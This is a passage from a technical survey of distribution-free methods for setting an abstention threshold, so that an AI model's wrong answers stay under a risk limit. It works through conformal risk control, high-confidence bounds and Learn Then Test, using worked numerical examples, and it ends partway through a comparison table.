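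A confidence interval that is valid for each threshold separately is not guaranteed to be valid for a threshold chosen after comparing many. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) considers a cancer study that may enrol only patients whose average risk of an adverse event within three months is at most 10%. Investigators typically compare many thresholds and choose the one that admits the most patients at an acceptable event rate.

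One remedy is to choose the threshold on some labels and test it on others. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to decide which of a language model's mathematical answers to accept, compares this with using all the labels for both steps. When a development set determines the threshold and a separate calibration set tests it, only estimation error at a fixed threshold remains, but the test has fewer labels. When the same labels serve both purposes, the method divides the tolerated failure probability among all the thresholds on a list drawn up beforehand, so every threshold requires stronger evidence.

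### Bounding the error at every threshold at once

A more general protection against selection is *uniform convergence*, a bound on the gap between empirical and true risk that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. If it holds, the way the operator chose the threshold no longer matters. For thresholds on a single score, the standard result is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The version needed here is

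$$\mathbb{P}\left(\sup_t\,[R(t)-\hat R_n(t)] > \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where the supremum is the largest amount by which the sample understates the risk at any threshold. The inequality compares the distribution of a random quantity with its distribution in a sample. It applies because $R(t)$ is the probability that a draft is wrong and scores above $t$. It does not directly cover the selective error rate, which also divides by the share of questions answered.

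Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the margin that the operator must leave:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 500$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To be 90% sure of meeting a 5% limit, the operator must keep the empirical risk to 0.2%, which permits one wrong answer instead of 25. In the earlier example with easy, medium and hard questions, this would limit the operator to answering a third of the easy questions, and coverage would fall from 93.5% to about 20%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.5 points, so even a threshold with no errors in the sample would fail. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives the two-sided version, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ and also protects against overstating the risk, but an operator who only has to stay under a limit does not need that protection.

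Because the margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes four times as many labels. With 5,000 labels, the margin is 1.5 points, which permits only 174 wrong answers instead of 250. A margin of one point would take about 11,500 labels.

The margin is this large because the inequality uses the same margin for every error rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate of 50%, where sampling error is largest. With 500 examples, the standard deviation of an empirical rate is 2.2 percentage points if the true rate is 50% but only 1.0 if it is 5%. Requiring the bound to hold at every threshold is not the cause, since Vovk obtains the same margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which concerns a single fixed threshold and also uses one margin for all error rates.

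Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove a version whose margin adapts to the standard deviation at each threshold. They also show that making this version hold at all thresholds at once requires an extra factor that depends on $\log\log n$, which grows extremely slowly. They don't state the values of the constants in their result, so an operator can't use it to calculate a margin for 500 questions.

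*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) gives a bound that an operator can calculate for any chosen range of thresholds. Its margin depends on the true rates within that range. With $n = 500$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the margin is 1.9 percentage points for all thresholds with a true risk of at most 5%.

That range includes $t^*$, so with 90% probability the empirical risk at $t^*$ is at least 3.05%. When it is, any threshold with an empirical risk below 3.05% must be stricter than $t^*$ and therefore within the limit. The operator can now permit 15 wrong answers instead of one. In the example with three types of question, the assistant could then answer all the easy questions and about 80% of the medium ones, for a coverage of 84%. Most of the coverage lost under the simpler bound was therefore avoidable.

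### When a small average excess is harmless

The plug-in threshold arguably does little damage. With 500 labels, its average excess over the limit is 0.19 percentage points, or about two extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Permitting 24 errors instead of 25 removes this average excess, but the chance of exceeding the limit is still 47%.

The reply is sound when many independent calibrations contribute to one total and each wrong answer does about equal harm. A company might run hundreds of assistants, each calibrated on its own 500 labelled questions, and care about the total number of wrong answers. Assistants with a true risk of 4% would largely offset those with 6%. Errors would also offset each other for a single assistant if the operator draws a new calibration set every week and judges the assistant by its total wrong answers for the year. The reply also holds if 5% is a rough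 target and nothing in particular happens at 5.5%.

A guarantee that holds only on average fails for an operator who calibrates once and has promised to stay within 5%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, treat the coverage of such a deployment as a single draw from the Beta distribution. In their example, 30 calibration examples set a threshold that should cover 90% of cases. Even with the correction that makes average coverage at least 90%, actual coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 85% and about a 4% chance of being below 80%. In the assistant's case, one calibration set in 20 gives a true risk above 6.9%. At a million questions a month, that is at least 19,000 more wrong answers each month than the limit allows, until someone recalibrates.

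Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues raise the same objection for safety-critical engineering. Their example is a model that predicts stress-related failures in aircraft. Engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have very little data even when the whole dataset is large.

The reply also fails when each of several systems must meet the limit separately. A company that has 20 assistants with independent calibration sets of 500 should expect 11 to exceed 5%, and the chance that all 20 comply is about one in ten million.

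The excess is this small only for a single score and a monotone loss. The operator who tried 20 scoring formulas ended up a percentage point over the limit, and averaging over repeated attempts would not remove the excess, because every candidate was over the limit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* identifies a related danger when teams keep revising a change until its test score passes. Normally, most released changes score well above the threshold and carry less risk than the limit allows, which leaves room for estimation error. If teams stop revising as soon as a change passes, the released changes cluster just above the threshold, leaving less room for that error.

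## Guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets

Permitting 24 wrong answers instead of 25 removes the plug-in threshold's average excess over the limit. This correction is a special case of a general method that gives a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets for any bounded, monotone loss, even when the model is poor. The method grew out of *split conformal prediction*, which adds a range of plausible values to a model's prediction.

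Suppose a model predicts delivery times. The user takes 100 past deliveries that played no part in fitting the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and sorts the errors. For 90% coverage, the user picks the 91st smallest error, $q$, and reports the next prediction as a range, plus or minus $q$. If the 101 deliveries are exchangeable and no errors tie, the next error is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. The range contains the true time if that rank is 91 or lower, which happens with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest error would give 90/101, or 89.1%, which is slightly too low.

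In general, the user takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. Any other measure of how badly an answer fits the model can replace the error. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee holds even for a very poor model, which produces wide ranges. Average coverage under this rule is never below the target, unlike with the uncorrected sample quantile, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that it exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

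### One imaginary worst case

A prediction range either contains the true value or does not, but many losses come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark on a scan. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to such losses. Let $B$ be the largest loss that any example can have. Their rule chooses

$$\hat t = \inf\left\{t : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Z_i;t) + B\right) \le \alpha\right\},$$

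where the infimum is, in effect, the lowest threshold that meets the condition. The $B$ stands for one imaginary extra example that has the worst possible loss at every threshold. The operator adds it to the calibration set and then takes the most permissive threshold that still meets the limit. If no threshold does, the operator uses the strictest one available.

For the assistant, $B = 1$. If it releases $k$ wrong answers on the 500 questions, the condition is $(k+1)/501 \le 0.05$, so $k$ can be at most 24. With fewer than 19 labelled questions, the 1 added to $k$ would push the left side above 0.05 even if $k = 0$, and the assistant would have to abstain on every question.

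When the loss is 0 or 1, the rule is equivalent to split conformal prediction. Each question gets the confidence score of its draft if the draft is wrong, and a value below every possible score if the draft is right. The threshold is the 476th smallest of these 500 values, since $501 \times 0.95$ rounds up to 476. This leaves 24 wrong drafts with scores above the threshold.

### Why the average stays within the limit

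The proof compares the operator's threshold with $t'$, the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ questions, including the next one, is at most $\alpha$. The operator can't calculate $t'$ in practice because it depends on the next question and its label. $t'$ exists if the strictest threshold keeps the loss on every example within $\alpha$, as it does when the assistant always abstains at that threshold and so has a loss of zero. The proof also needs the loss to be right-continuous, which means that a loss that drops at some threshold already has its lower value there. The average is then within the limit at $t'$ itself and not only at thresholds just above it.

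Exchangeability comes in next. Shuffle the 501 questions so that nobody can tell which one is new. The threshold $t'$ stays the same, because it depends on the collection and not on the order. Each of the 501 is equally likely to be the new question, so its expected loss is the average over the collection:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_{n+1};t') \mid \text{the shuffled collection}] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\ell(Z_i;t') \le \alpha.$$

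The assistant gives wrong answers to at most 25 of the 501 questions at $t'$, so the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 25/501. This bound holds for every possible collection, so it also holds on average over collections.

The operator does not know the new question's loss, but that loss is bounded by $B$, so any threshold that meets the limit with $B$ in the sum would also meet it with the real loss. The operator's threshold $\hat t$ is therefore at least as strict as $t'$. This also holds when no threshold meets the limit with $B$ in the sum, because the operator then uses the strictest threshold.

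The last step uses the monotone loss. Since $\hat t$ is at least as strict as $t'$, the loss on the new question can't be higher at $\hat t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_{n+1};\hat t)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_{n+1};t')] \le \alpha.$$

The first inequality can fail for a loss that can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, such as the selective error rate, even though everything before it still holds.

The proof doesn't rely on independence, a large sample or an accurate model. It also doesn't show that the resulting policy is useful. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which uses the rule to limit confident errors in a language model's chain-of-thought reasoning, points out that a policy that always abstains trivially satisfies the guarantee.

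### How far below the limit the average can fall

A rule that was needlessly strict would also satisfy the guarantee, so Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z_{n+1};\hat t)] \ge \alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

This needs more assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one population, losses can't be negative, and the probability that an example's loss jumps at any given threshold must be zero. For the assistant, the last condition means that scores are continuous. The limit must also be low enough that the assistant would exceed it by answering everything. An assistant that gets only 2% of questions wrong when it answers everything won't get more than 2% wrong under any rule.

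The bound includes $B/(n+1)$ twice, once for the imaginary example and once for the size of the steps in the average loss. As the threshold falls, examples raise the average one at a time, each by at most $B/(n+1)$, and the rule may have to stop just before a step that would exceed the limit. If many examples share a score, they raise the average together in one large step, as the hard questions did in the earlier example.

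For losses that are always 0 or 1, the shortfall is at most $1/(n+1)$, so the assistant's average true risk is between 4.8% and 5%. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss with an intermediate value whose shortfall comes arbitrarily close to $2B/(n+1)$.

They also tested the rule on four tasks with losses that come in degrees, using 1,000 random splits of the data for each:

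| Task | Loss | Calibration examples | Limit | Average risk | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking polyps in images of the gut | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% | 1.14 points |
| Answering factual questions with a set of candidates | One minus the best word-overlap score | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% | 1.50 points |
| Listing the objects in a photograph | Share of objects missed | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% | 0.52 points |
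| Placing an image in a tree of categories | Distance from the true category | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 0.11 points |

The averages are just below the limits, as the theory predicts. In the first three tasks the standard deviation is several times the gap between the average and the limit, so many individual splits must have exceeded it. (Part of this spread comes from measuring the risk on a finite test set.)

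### An average below 5% and a 47% chance of exceeding it

With 24 permitted errors, the assistant's true risk follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 25/501, or 4.99%, but it exceeds 5% for about 47% of calibration sets.

Both figures are correct because the excesses and shortfalls nearly cancel. The true risk averages 5.8% in the 47% of calibration sets where it is over the limit, and 4.3% in the other 53%. One set in 20 gives a true risk above 6.7%. The correction shifts the distribution of true risk down by 0.2 percentage points, which is small compared with its standard deviation of about one point, so most of the calibration sets that exceeded the limit without the correction still do.

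As the number of labels $n$ grows, the gap between the average risk and the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than the spread of the true risk across calibration sets, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A better rule for choosing the threshold can't remove this difference. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that, for any method that sets a threshold on a fixed score, the expected coverage error for a given calibration set is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case.

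Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often conformal risk control exceeds its limit on real data. The task was to list the objects in photographs. With 1,000 calibration examples, the method exceeded its limit in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied conformal risk control to language models with the same loss as the assistant. They trained models to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens, then used conformal risk control to decide which answers to submit. Their score is the average surprisal of the tenth of the tokens in the written answer with the highest surprisal. They set a limit of 6.5% on the share of problems for which a wrong answer is submitted. On a difficult set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model submitted wrong answers to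 30.3% of problems without the threshold and 5.8% with it. On another set, the share with the threshold was 7.1%, above the limit.

The 7.1% is not evidence against the theorem. Chen and Li describe recalibrating on a few hundred labelled problems. If they used 300, the rule would permit 18 wrong answers, and random variation in which problems were drawn for calibration would alone give the true risk a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all problems, not of submitted answers. On the second set, the model submitted answers to only 41% of problems, so about 17% of its submitted answers were wrong.

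### The objection that an organisation calibrates only once

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the average guarantee describes a procedure hospitals don't follow. A hospital trains a model, calibrates it on a set of expert-labelled cases that may be small, and then uses it on many patients with little or no recalibration. The guarantee describes the error rate the hospital would see if it drew a fresh calibration set before each round of patients, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinical practice.

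The hospital's error rate averages over many patients, but the decisions for all of them depend on the same calibration set. If that set was unlucky, treating more patients does not bring the error rate back towards the target. Kladny and colleagues worry that a guarantee that holds for calibration sets of any size may encourage clinicians to rely on sets that are too small.

They demonstrated the problem on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine tissue types. They trained the model on 10,000 images and used the rest for calibration and testing. For each image, the method output a set of possible types and aimed to include the true one 90% of the time. They repeated the calibration with many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images and measured the coverage from each. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees. But 19% of the calibration sets with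 10 images gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

A short calculation reproduces the 19%. With $n = 10$ and a target of 90%, the rule takes the $\lceil 11 \times 0.9\rceil = 10$th smallest score, which is the largest of the ten. Coverage is below 85% exactly when all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution. For independent images and continuous scores, the probability is

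$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.197.$$

The corresponding probabilities are about 11% for 50 images and 1.5% for 200. These numbers don't depend on the model or the medical setting, so any classifier with continuous scores would have given nearly the same result. The experiment confirms a known distribution rather than revealing a weakness specific to tissue images.

Snell and Griffiths raised the same objection earlier in 2025, using an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. An astronaut about to leave for Mars wants to know whether this spacecraft will last the journey, and the average lifetime of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft is little comfort.

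### When the average is the relevant quantity

Some organisations experience the average over calibration sets, or something close to it, for example because they recalibrate continually. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* considers a protocol in which the true label arrives after every prediction and is added to the data used for the next one. If the method breaks ties at random, its errors on successive cases are independent, and each occurs with probability exactly equal to the chosen error rate. The share of errors therefore converges to that rate with probability one.

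Successive calibration sets in this result overlap almost completely, so the hospital would need only one new label after each case rather than a fresh set of labelled cases each time. That is still a heavy requirement. For the assistant, people would have to mark every draft, including the ones that users never saw.

An organisation with many separately calibrated systems also comes close to the average error rate, because the systems' deviations from it largely cancel. If 100 assistants handle equal numbers of questions and each has its own 500 labels, their combined error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. It still has a 46% chance of exceeding 5%, because the rule leaves almost no margin, but only about a 1.5% chance of exceeding 5.2%. If the assistants shared one calibration set and one threshold, their deviations would not cancel.

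The average is also the right quantity for an operator who cares only about the expected total loss. Suppose one assistant receives a million questions. Before anyone draws calibration data, the expected number of wrong answers is about 49,900, whether the operator calibrates once or draws a new set for every question, because the expectation of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. The standard deviation, however, is about 220 wrong answers if every question has its own calibration set and about 9,700 if they all share one. An operator who pays a fixed compensation for each wrong answer and can absorb the variation may be indifferent between the two. An operator who loses a licence if the error rate reaches 5.5% has reason to prefer separate sets, because a shared set makes that much more likely.

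Snell and Griffiths interpret the rule without imaginary calibration sets, by treating the observed losses as fixed and the population as unknown. For each threshold, they derive a distribution that bounds the true risk from above, whatever the operator believed beforehand. Its mean is $\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_i \ell(Z_i;t) + B\right)$, the same quantity that conformal risk control keeps within $\alpha$. An operator with one calibration set can therefore read the rule as a limit on the expected risk given those labels. This partly answers the objection, but the limit is still on a mean. For the assistant, the bounding distribution is the same Beta distribution as before, so we can conclude only that the probability of a true risk above 5% is at most 47%.

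Prinster and colleagues defend average guarantees on other grounds. Their method limits how far a new policy departs from a safe one, and controls risk on average over both contexts and calibration data. They call this the natural guarantee for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population, and accept that it is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. This is a good reason to average over the cases a system will meet, since a regulator who approves a triage system is judging its overall error rate. The argument is weaker for averaging over calibration sets. A hospital also makes a population-level decision, but if it calibrates only once, an unrepresentative calibration set can affect all its patients.

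## Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

An operator who calibrates only once can ask for a high-confidence guarantee, which means that the true risk exceeds the limit for at most a fraction $\delta$ of all possible calibration sets. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is at most one set in 20. The average rule permits 24 wrong answers among 500, and the true risk then exceeds the limit for 47% of sets, so the operator has to permit fewer wrong answers.

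### Tolerance regions

Statisticians studied guarantees of this form long before machine learning. A *tolerance region* is a range, calculated from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer takes 100 independent measurements. At least 95% of the population lies below the largest measurement unless all 100 came from the lowest 95%, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

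Vovk, whose references go back to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks, points out that classical statistics had two kinds of tolerance region. One kind contains the stated share on average over samples, and the other contains it with high probability. A conformal predictor is both at once, but at different levels. If it aims for an average error rate of $\varepsilon$, its true error rate is at most some larger value $E$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

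$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,E) \le \lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) - 1 \rfloor) \le \delta,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For continuous scores, the guarantee holds only if this condition does.

For the assistant, $n = 500$ and both $E$ and $\delta$ are 0.05. The condition holds for $\varepsilon = 17/501$, or about 3.4%, but not for $18/501$. The operator could therefore keep the average rule and lower its limit from 5% to 3.4%.

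### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues built the same calculation into a rule for any classifier that produces a score. The user sorts the scores of $n$ held-out examples from the class whose errors matter more, and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off. (An *order statistic* is a value identified by its rank in a sample.) Let $t^*$ be the cut-off with a true error rate of exactly $\alpha$. The chosen cut-off breaks the limit only if it falls below $t^*$, which means that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fell below $t^*$. Each score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of breaking the limit is

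$$v(k) = \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\,1-\alpha) \ge k).$$

The rule takes the smallest $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$. If scores can tie, the true chance may be lower than $v(k)$ but not higher.

In Neyman–Pearson classification, $n$ counts only the examples of one class, but for the assistant it counts all 500 questions because the 5% limit applies to all of them. Right drafts again get a value below every possible score. The rule then gives $k = 484$, which leaves 16 wrong drafts above the threshold. The chance of exceeding the 5% limit is 3.4% with 16 permitted errors and 5.6% with 17.

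The true risk now follows a Beta(17, 484) distribution, with a mean of 17/501, or 3.4%, so this threshold also meets the average guarantee. The last column of the table gives the average coverage in the earlier example with easy, medium and hard questions, assuming the operator breaks ties at random.

| Rule | Wrong answers permitted | Chance that the true risk exceeds 5% | Average true risk | Average coverage |
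|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 25 | 55% | 5.2% | 94% |
| Average guarantee | 24 | 47% | 5.0% | 93% |
| High confidence, $\delta = 0.10$ | 18 | 8.6% | 3.8% | 89% |
| High confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ | 16 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 86% |
| High confidence, $\delta = 0.01$ | 13 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 82% |

The best policy with known probabilities answered 93.5% of questions. At $\delta = 0.05$, the assistant withholds about seven more answers per 100 questions than that policy. Between five and six of those answers would have been correct, and fewer than two wrong. In return, the chance that the true risk exceeds 6% falls to 0.3%.

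Tong and colleagues tested the rule on the simulation in which about half of the plug-in classifiers exceeded a 5% error limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of the classifiers built with the rule stayed within the limit. Their algorithm normally uses half of the examples from the important class to train the score and the other half to set the cut-off. That left about 250 examples for the cut-off, enough to permit six errors. Users can also repeat the split and have the resulting classifiers vote. The proof covers only a single split, but in simulations voting kept the error within the limit and reduced the other kind of error.

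For a fixed $k$, the formula also gives an upper confidence limit for the true error rate at that cut-off, which is the smallest $\alpha$ with $v(k) \le \delta$. Tong and colleagues plot this limit for every $k$ against the other error rate, to help users who have no target $\alpha$ in mind. In one example, political scientists want to predict state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, 60 of which preceded a mass killing. If they will accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases, the plot suggests a limit of about 20% on missed killings.

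Each point on the plot is valid on its own, but if a user chooses the limit by picking the most attractive point, $\delta$ no longer bounds the chance of exceeding that limit. An unlucky sample with too few high scores makes the cut-offs look better than they are on both axes, so the choice partly favors points that look good because of sampling error.

#### Small calibration sets

The two kinds of guarantee differ most when calibration data are scarce. In December 2025, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues proposed a correction for that case, which changes how engineers adjust a model's error ranges so that the guarantee gives probabilistic information about the coverage of the one predictor they have. The method remains informative for small calibration sets and converges to standard conformal prediction as the calibration set grows.

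Vovk's condition gives the size of the correction needed for high confidence. Suppose engineers have 50 calibration cases and want 90% coverage. The standard rule uses the 46th smallest error, and coverage falls below 90% for 43% of calibration sets. To reduce that share to 5% or less, they need to use the 49th smallest error, which raises average coverage from 90.2% to 96.1%. With 5,000 cases, average coverage would only have to rise to about 90.7%.

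### An upper confidence bound at each threshold

Counting permitted errors works only when every loss is 0 or 1. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the high-confidence guarantee to losses of other sizes. In its introductory example, a system reads a brain scan and returns a set of possible diagnoses. The loss is 100 if the set omits a stroke that the patient has had, and 0.1 if it omits "normal" when the scan is normal. Adding diagnoses to the set never increases the loss, so the size of the set acts as the threshold.

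The method needs an upper confidence bound $\hat R^+(t)$ on the true risk at each threshold. For every fixed $t$, the bound must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(R(t) \le \hat R^+(t)) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The operator then picks the most permissive threshold for which the bound is below $\alpha$ there and at every stricter threshold:

$$\hat t = \inf\{t : \hat R^+(t') < \alpha \text{ for all } t' \ge t\}.$$

Intervals that are each valid only separately are enough to compare many thresholds here, unlike in the mistake described earlier, because the true risk never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Assume that the risk changes continuously, and let $t^*$ be the strictest threshold at which the true risk equals $\alpha$. If the true risk at the chosen threshold exceeds $\alpha$, that threshold must be more permissive than $t^*$. The rule also requires the bound to be below $\alpha$ at every threshold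 stricter than the chosen one, including $t^*$. So the bound at $t^*$ was below $\alpha$, although the true risk there was exactly $\alpha$.

The operator breaks the limit only if the bound fails at $t^*$. The operator does not know $t^*$, but $t^*$ does not depend on the calibration set, so the bound fails there with probability at most $\delta$. This probability stays the same however many other thresholds the operator looks at, even if the bound fails at some of them.

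The proof requires only the true risk to be monotone, whereas the proof of the average guarantee requires the loss to be monotone on every example. However, the confidence bounds that Bates and colleagues use assume independent draws, while the average guarantee needs only exchangeability.

### Three bounds on the same data

The choice of bound determines how much usefulness the operator gives up. For losses of 0 or 1, the tightest is the exact binomial bound, which is the largest risk $r$ at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least $\delta$. With 500 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4.8% for 16 errors and above 5% for 17, so it picks the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

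The *Hoeffding–Bentkus bound* works for any loss between 0 and 1. It uses the tighter of two inequalities. One is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality that adapts to the error rate. The other, due to Bentkus, limits the probability of a misleadingly low average loss to $e$ (about 2.7) times the probability for a 0-or-1 loss with the same mean. The assistant's losses are already 0 or 1, so this factor makes the bound looser than it needs to be. At a true risk of 5%, the probability of fifteen or fewer errors is 2.0%, but the Bentkus inequality gives a bound of 5.4%.

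The *betting bound*, which Bates and colleagues adapted from work by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the true risk is below some value $r$. Each example multiplies the gambler's money by $1 - \nu(L - r)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\nu$ is the stake, so the money grows when the loss is below $r$ and shrinks when it is above. If the true risk is $r$ or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$, here 20 units, is at most $\delta$. If the money does reach that level, the operator can rule out $r$. The bound is the smallest $r$ the operator can rule out. The gambler raises the stake when past losses have varied little, which makes the bound tighter for low-variance losses.

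Applied to the same 500 questions with a limit of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds permit very different numbers of errors:

| Bound | Wrong answers permitted |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 16 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 14 |
| Betting | About 11, if the errors are spread evenly through the sample |
| Simple Hoeffding | None, and even a threshold with no errors fails |
| Normal approximation | 18, but the chance of exceeding the limit is then 8.6% |

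The betting figure depends on the order of the examples, because the gambler sets each stake using only the earlier examples. The normal approximation, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the empirical risk, appears to be the most generous, but it fails more often than the nominal 5%. Bates and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, particularly when the true risk was small and the sample was not large.

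Their simulations compared the bounds on up to a million random samples per setting, with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. For 0-or-1 losses, the betting and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds performed similarly. For losses that can also take intermediate values, the betting bound was the tightest in every case. They recommend the exact binomial bound for 0-or-1 losses and the betting bound for all other bounded losses.

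An extreme example shows why variance matters. Suppose a system marks tumours on scans and misses exactly 4% of the tumour on each of 500 calibration scans. The betting bound easily certifies a limit of 5%. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound does not, because it treats an average of 0.04 much as if the system had missed 20 tumours entirely and marked the other 480 perfectly.

If losses have no upper limit, any finite sample could miss a rare but enormous one. Bates and colleagues prove that a bound on the expected loss that is valid for every distribution of such losses must be infinite with probability at least $1-\delta$. An operator who measures harm in money, for example, has to cap the loss or assume something about how variable it is.

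### Learn Then Test

The argument about $t^*$ fails if the true risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by treating the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. The operator lists candidate thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_M$ in advance. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its true risk exceeds the limit:

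$$H_j : R(t_j) > \alpha.$$

The evidence against $H_j$ is a *p-value*, which for 0-or-1 losses is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$. With $K_j$ errors among the 500 questions, it is

$$p_j = \mathbb{P}(\mathrm{Bin}(500,\alpha) \le K_j).$$

If the limit applies to the answers given, the test uses the number of answers released at that threshold instead of 500. For example, if the assistant releases 300 answers, a test with $\delta = 0.05$ passes only if at most eight are wrong, even though 5% of 300 is 15.

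A single test at level $\delta$ wrongly passes a bad threshold with probability at most $\delta$. Testing more thresholds creates more chances of a wrong pass. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides $\delta$ equally among the thresholds. By the *union bound*, the chance that any bad threshold passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is still at most $\delta$.

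The limit on errors gets stricter as the list of thresholds grows. On the assistant's 500 questions, a single threshold may have at most 16 errors. Each threshold may have at most 11 in a list of 20, 10 in a list of 100, and 7 in a list of 1,000. Nearby thresholds release almost the same answers, so their tests tend to succeed or fail together, but the union bound does not account for this.

#### Testing in a fixed order

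*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds. The operator puts the thresholds in order, usually from strict to permissive, and tests each at the full level $\delta$. Testing stops at the first threshold that fails, and the operator may use any that passed.

The procedure can pass a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the order, because otherwise it stops there or earlier. That test wrongly passes with probability at most $\delta$, however many thresholds come after it. For a single score and a monotone loss, the result is the same as with an exact upper confidence bound, so the assistant may again make 16 errors if the list of thresholds is fine enough.

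The proof requires the operator to set the order without looking at the calibration data, so that the first bad threshold is the same for every calibration set. Suppose the operator has 20 candidate policies with different scoring formulas, each with a true risk just above 5%, and assume for simplicity that their errors are independent. Each has a 3.4% chance of passing its test by making 16 errors or fewer. In a fixed order, the same candidate is always tested first, so the chance of certifying a bad policy is 3.4%. If the operator starts with the candidate that made the fewest errors, the first test passes whenever any of the 20 would have passed, and the chance of that is 50%.

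The order of the tests can come from prior knowledge or from separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that learns the order from one part of the labels and runs the tests on the rest. The guarantee holds for any fixed order, but with a poor one the testing may stop almost immediately. An operator who is unsure where to begin can start from several places and divide $\delta$ among them. With two starting points, the assistant is allowed 15 errors instead of 16. A more general method gives each threshold a share of $\delta$ and, when a threshold passes its test, transfers its share to other thresholds.

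After the tests, the operator can choose any of the certified thresholds, even by reusing the calibration data. The guarantee holds for all of them at once, so picking the one with the highest coverage doesn't invalidate it.

The same approach can enforce several limits together. A threshold must then pass a test for each limit, so its overall p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this with a classifier of small images that rejects pictures unlike its training data and gives a set of possible labels for the rest. It could wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures and omit the true label for at most 1% of those it accepted. With 8,000 calibration images and $\delta = 0.10$, the method broke a limit in 10% of random splits, which matches the rate $\delta$ allows, so the correction was no stricter than necessary.

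### Three rules on 47 model–dataset pairs

In October 2026, Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn Then Test with two simpler rules on the message and document filters described earlier and on systems that screen for prompt injections and unsafe agent behaviour. They tested up to eight models on each of six datasets, 47 pairs in all, and tried six risk limits on each pair, which gave 282 settings per rule. Each limit applies to the selective error rate, which for a document filter is the share of relevant documents among those discarded.

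The first rule sets the threshold to $\alpha$, as if the scores were exactly calibrated. The second is the plug-in rule, and the third is Learn Then Test with $\delta = 0.10$ and a fixed order from strict to permissive. For each rule, the table gives the number of settings where test-set risk exceeded the limit, out of those where Messoudi and Mansar could measure that risk.

| Risk limit | Threshold set at $\alpha$ | Plug-in | Learn Then Test |
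|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 |
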